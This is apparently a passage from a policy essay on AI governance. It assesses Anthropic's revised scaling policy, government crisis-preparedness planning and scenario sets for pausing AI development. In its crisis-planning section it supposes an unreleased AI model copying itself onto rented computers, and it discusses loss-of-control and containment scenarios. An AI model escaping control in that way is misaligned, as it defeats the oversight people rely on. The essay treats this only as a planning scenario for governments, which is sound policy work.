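The commitments had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, because its models were approaching the point where they might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. But on 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

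Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such trials finish.

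The threshold for automated AI research is just as hard to pin down. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way for AI to cross it is to double the fastest sustained rate of progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July. METR found a near-doubling in November, which is close enough to the threshold that people could disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic had crossed it, although METR may have used a different baseline.

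The company's other reasons concerned what it could achieve alone. It had hoped clear thresholds would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help. For example, a RAND study had concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

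This argument has some merit, but every company in a race can make it. If each waits for the others to become careful, none will pause first. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, where a pause would hurt the company most. A close race is plausible, since the leading American companies were within about two months of one another in 2025. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

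The company has replaced its old commitments with goals that it does not treat as binding and risk reports every three to six months. It grades its progress in public. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Public goals can pressure a company to do difficult work, but they don't oblige it to stop if the work fails.

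An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company was always free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A government that counted on Anthropic to pause would therefore have been relying on a rule that the company could rewrite before it became difficult to follow. Promises made in advance are more dependable when someone other than the promiser decides whether the condition has occurred and can enforce the response.

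Companies may still delay a model without having promised to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a release and restricted its employees' use of the model while it improved its safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company might extend the delay in January. But other people cannot plan around a voluntary delay, because the company can choose to end it.

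Amodei now wants Congress to write conditional pauses into law. One option he favours would block companies from training and deploying new models until they had suitable safeguards. A federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary. Such a law would not apply to developers in China, but it would apply to Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the company's reason for abandoning its earlier promise.

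### Working out what governments must be able to do

A trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the response. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials do not need to know how likely this is to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it would have the legal power to make the data centre switch the computers off. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask such questions about a whole collection of crises. (In their title, "capability" means something a government can do, not how able an AI system is.)

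They give two examples of planning that prepared for too few kinds of crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of abilities also focused on terrorism.

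Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios systematically to avoid such a bias. They considered four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and picked three factors for each, with two possible values per factor. A cyberattack, for example, could be intended or accidental, come from a few actors or many, and involve AI that acted alone or waited for human approval. This allows eight combinations per threat, or 32 in total, though they describe slightly fewer scenarios. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

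They then listed 65 government abilities, each consisting of an action and its target, such as containing the spread of an AI system's deployment. For every scenario, a rater judges whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Officials can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, such as counting the scenarios where an ability helps without doing severe damage, or counting only those where it changes the outcome of the crisis.

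Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one. Only one of the 13 was generally available without preparation. Getting the responsible institutions to act and taking joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start with these two before its members agree on how much risk to accept, for instance by naming the agency that would lead in each kind of crisis.

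Loss-of-control scenarios were especially demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 abilities, so a government that had built 11 might still fail. A ministry with 11 abilities would be misleading people if it reported being "85 percent prepared".

The number of indispensable abilities varied as much between scenarios of the same threat as between different threats. One scenario about concentration of power, in which a company or state wins the race to AGI, had no indispensable abilities. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners should pay more attention to the factors, such as whether anyone intends the harm, than to the name of the threat. However, they had deliberately made the scenarios within each threat as varied as possible, which would tend to produce such variation. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a single plan for "AI cyberattacks" or "superintelligence" covers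 every scenario under that name.

Each scenario in the collection could occur in at least two of the five British scenarios that departments use to test their policies. But a government would still need triggers for deciding when to invest in an ability, because the method does not cover timing.

### Scenarios about politics and about safety

Some earlier scenario sets sorted futures by what would most affect policy rather than by capability level. Anthropic's 2023 scenarios, for example, varied only in how difficult it would be to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis quotes the company's plan to develop better ways of making AI safe and of measuring whether it is safe. In the optimistic scenario the measurements would show that AI was safe, and in the pessimistic one they would help Anthropic convince other people that it was not.

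Research on measurement was therefore useful however hard safety turned out to be. But the plan depended on the measurements giving a clear answer, which they may not do. The biological tests of 2026, for example, were ambiguous.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios that differ in how governments respond to AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. In their preferred scenario, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it to impose a halt. In the US national project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, private companies lead development with few restrictions.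 In the sabotage scenario, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to attack them. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
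| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as good as every alternative on all four risks, so anyone who accepted the ratings and cared only about these risks would choose it under any sensible decision rule. But Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. The table also leaves out the possibility of a failed halt, in which some countries comply while others secretly continue development. Writing out that scenario step by step, as in scenario scrutiny, would help show how much the low ratings depend on every country cooperating.

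A government with little influence over which of the four responses prevails, such as Portugal's, might treat the response as a critical uncertainty and combine it with the three capability levels. The combination matters because a halt while AI was at the assistant level would lead to a very different world from a halt after it had reached the general level.

### When the extreme case is bad enough

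A policy that does acceptably in every scenario may do too little in those where it matters most. Mengesha and colleagues rated getting institutions to act as useful in many scenarios but decisive in only 4 percent of them. They rated containing an AI system's deployment as decisive in 32 percent, the highest figure for any ability. Some kinds of containment were necessary only in scenarios that threatened human existence, so a government that funded the most widely useful abilities first might never fund that containment.

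The best choice in the payoff table depends heavily on the size of the worst loss. With the original probabilities, strict licensing becomes better than staged rules once staged rules score below about −21 at the superintelligent level. If the government adds the trigger described above, licensing becomes better only once the loss exceeds about 96 points. If the loss were 1,000 points and there were no trigger, licensing would be better whenever the chance of superintelligence exceeded about 0.4 percent. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction will therefore find almost any gradual policy too weak, even if they think superintelligence is unlikely.

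This disagreement resurfaced in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but argued for legal limits on the speed of development. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared this wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the waits would add only 84 days in total, less time than most parliaments need to pass a law.

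Small risks also accumulate. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year becomes a chance of about 63 percent over a century. A policy that looks robust in a scenario ending in 2030 may be unacceptable if the annual risk never falls, so officials should check whether it falls over time under that policy.

Yet an extreme loss does not automatically justify an extreme policy. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. The score of 0 for strict licensing assumes that licensing works. If a developer in another country built a superintelligence anyway, licensing would still have had its drawbacks at the lower levels and would have given little protection at the highest one. Officials who raise their estimate of the worst loss should take equal care in estimating the probability that their policy would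 prevent it.

Preparing a drastic measure can be much less disruptive than using it. Barnett and Scher make this argument for the off switch. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should support it, because it could also help against terrorism and conflict between states. A government could pass emergency powers, keep track of the largest data centres and develop ways to verify an agreement with its rivals, while leaving staged rules in force. This approach is less robust than it sounds because a government could abuse the power to stop AI development, so the law would need independent oversight and a clear statement of who could use the switch.

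A government also has to finish its preparations before it needs them. In the *AI 2027* storyline, superintelligence arrives only about five months after general AI, and a government that began negotiating a halt at the start of that period would probably be too late. A government that expects so little warning and cannot build an off switch in time has to decide whether to adopt strict licensing now, even though it would lose most of the benefits if AI stays at the assistant level.
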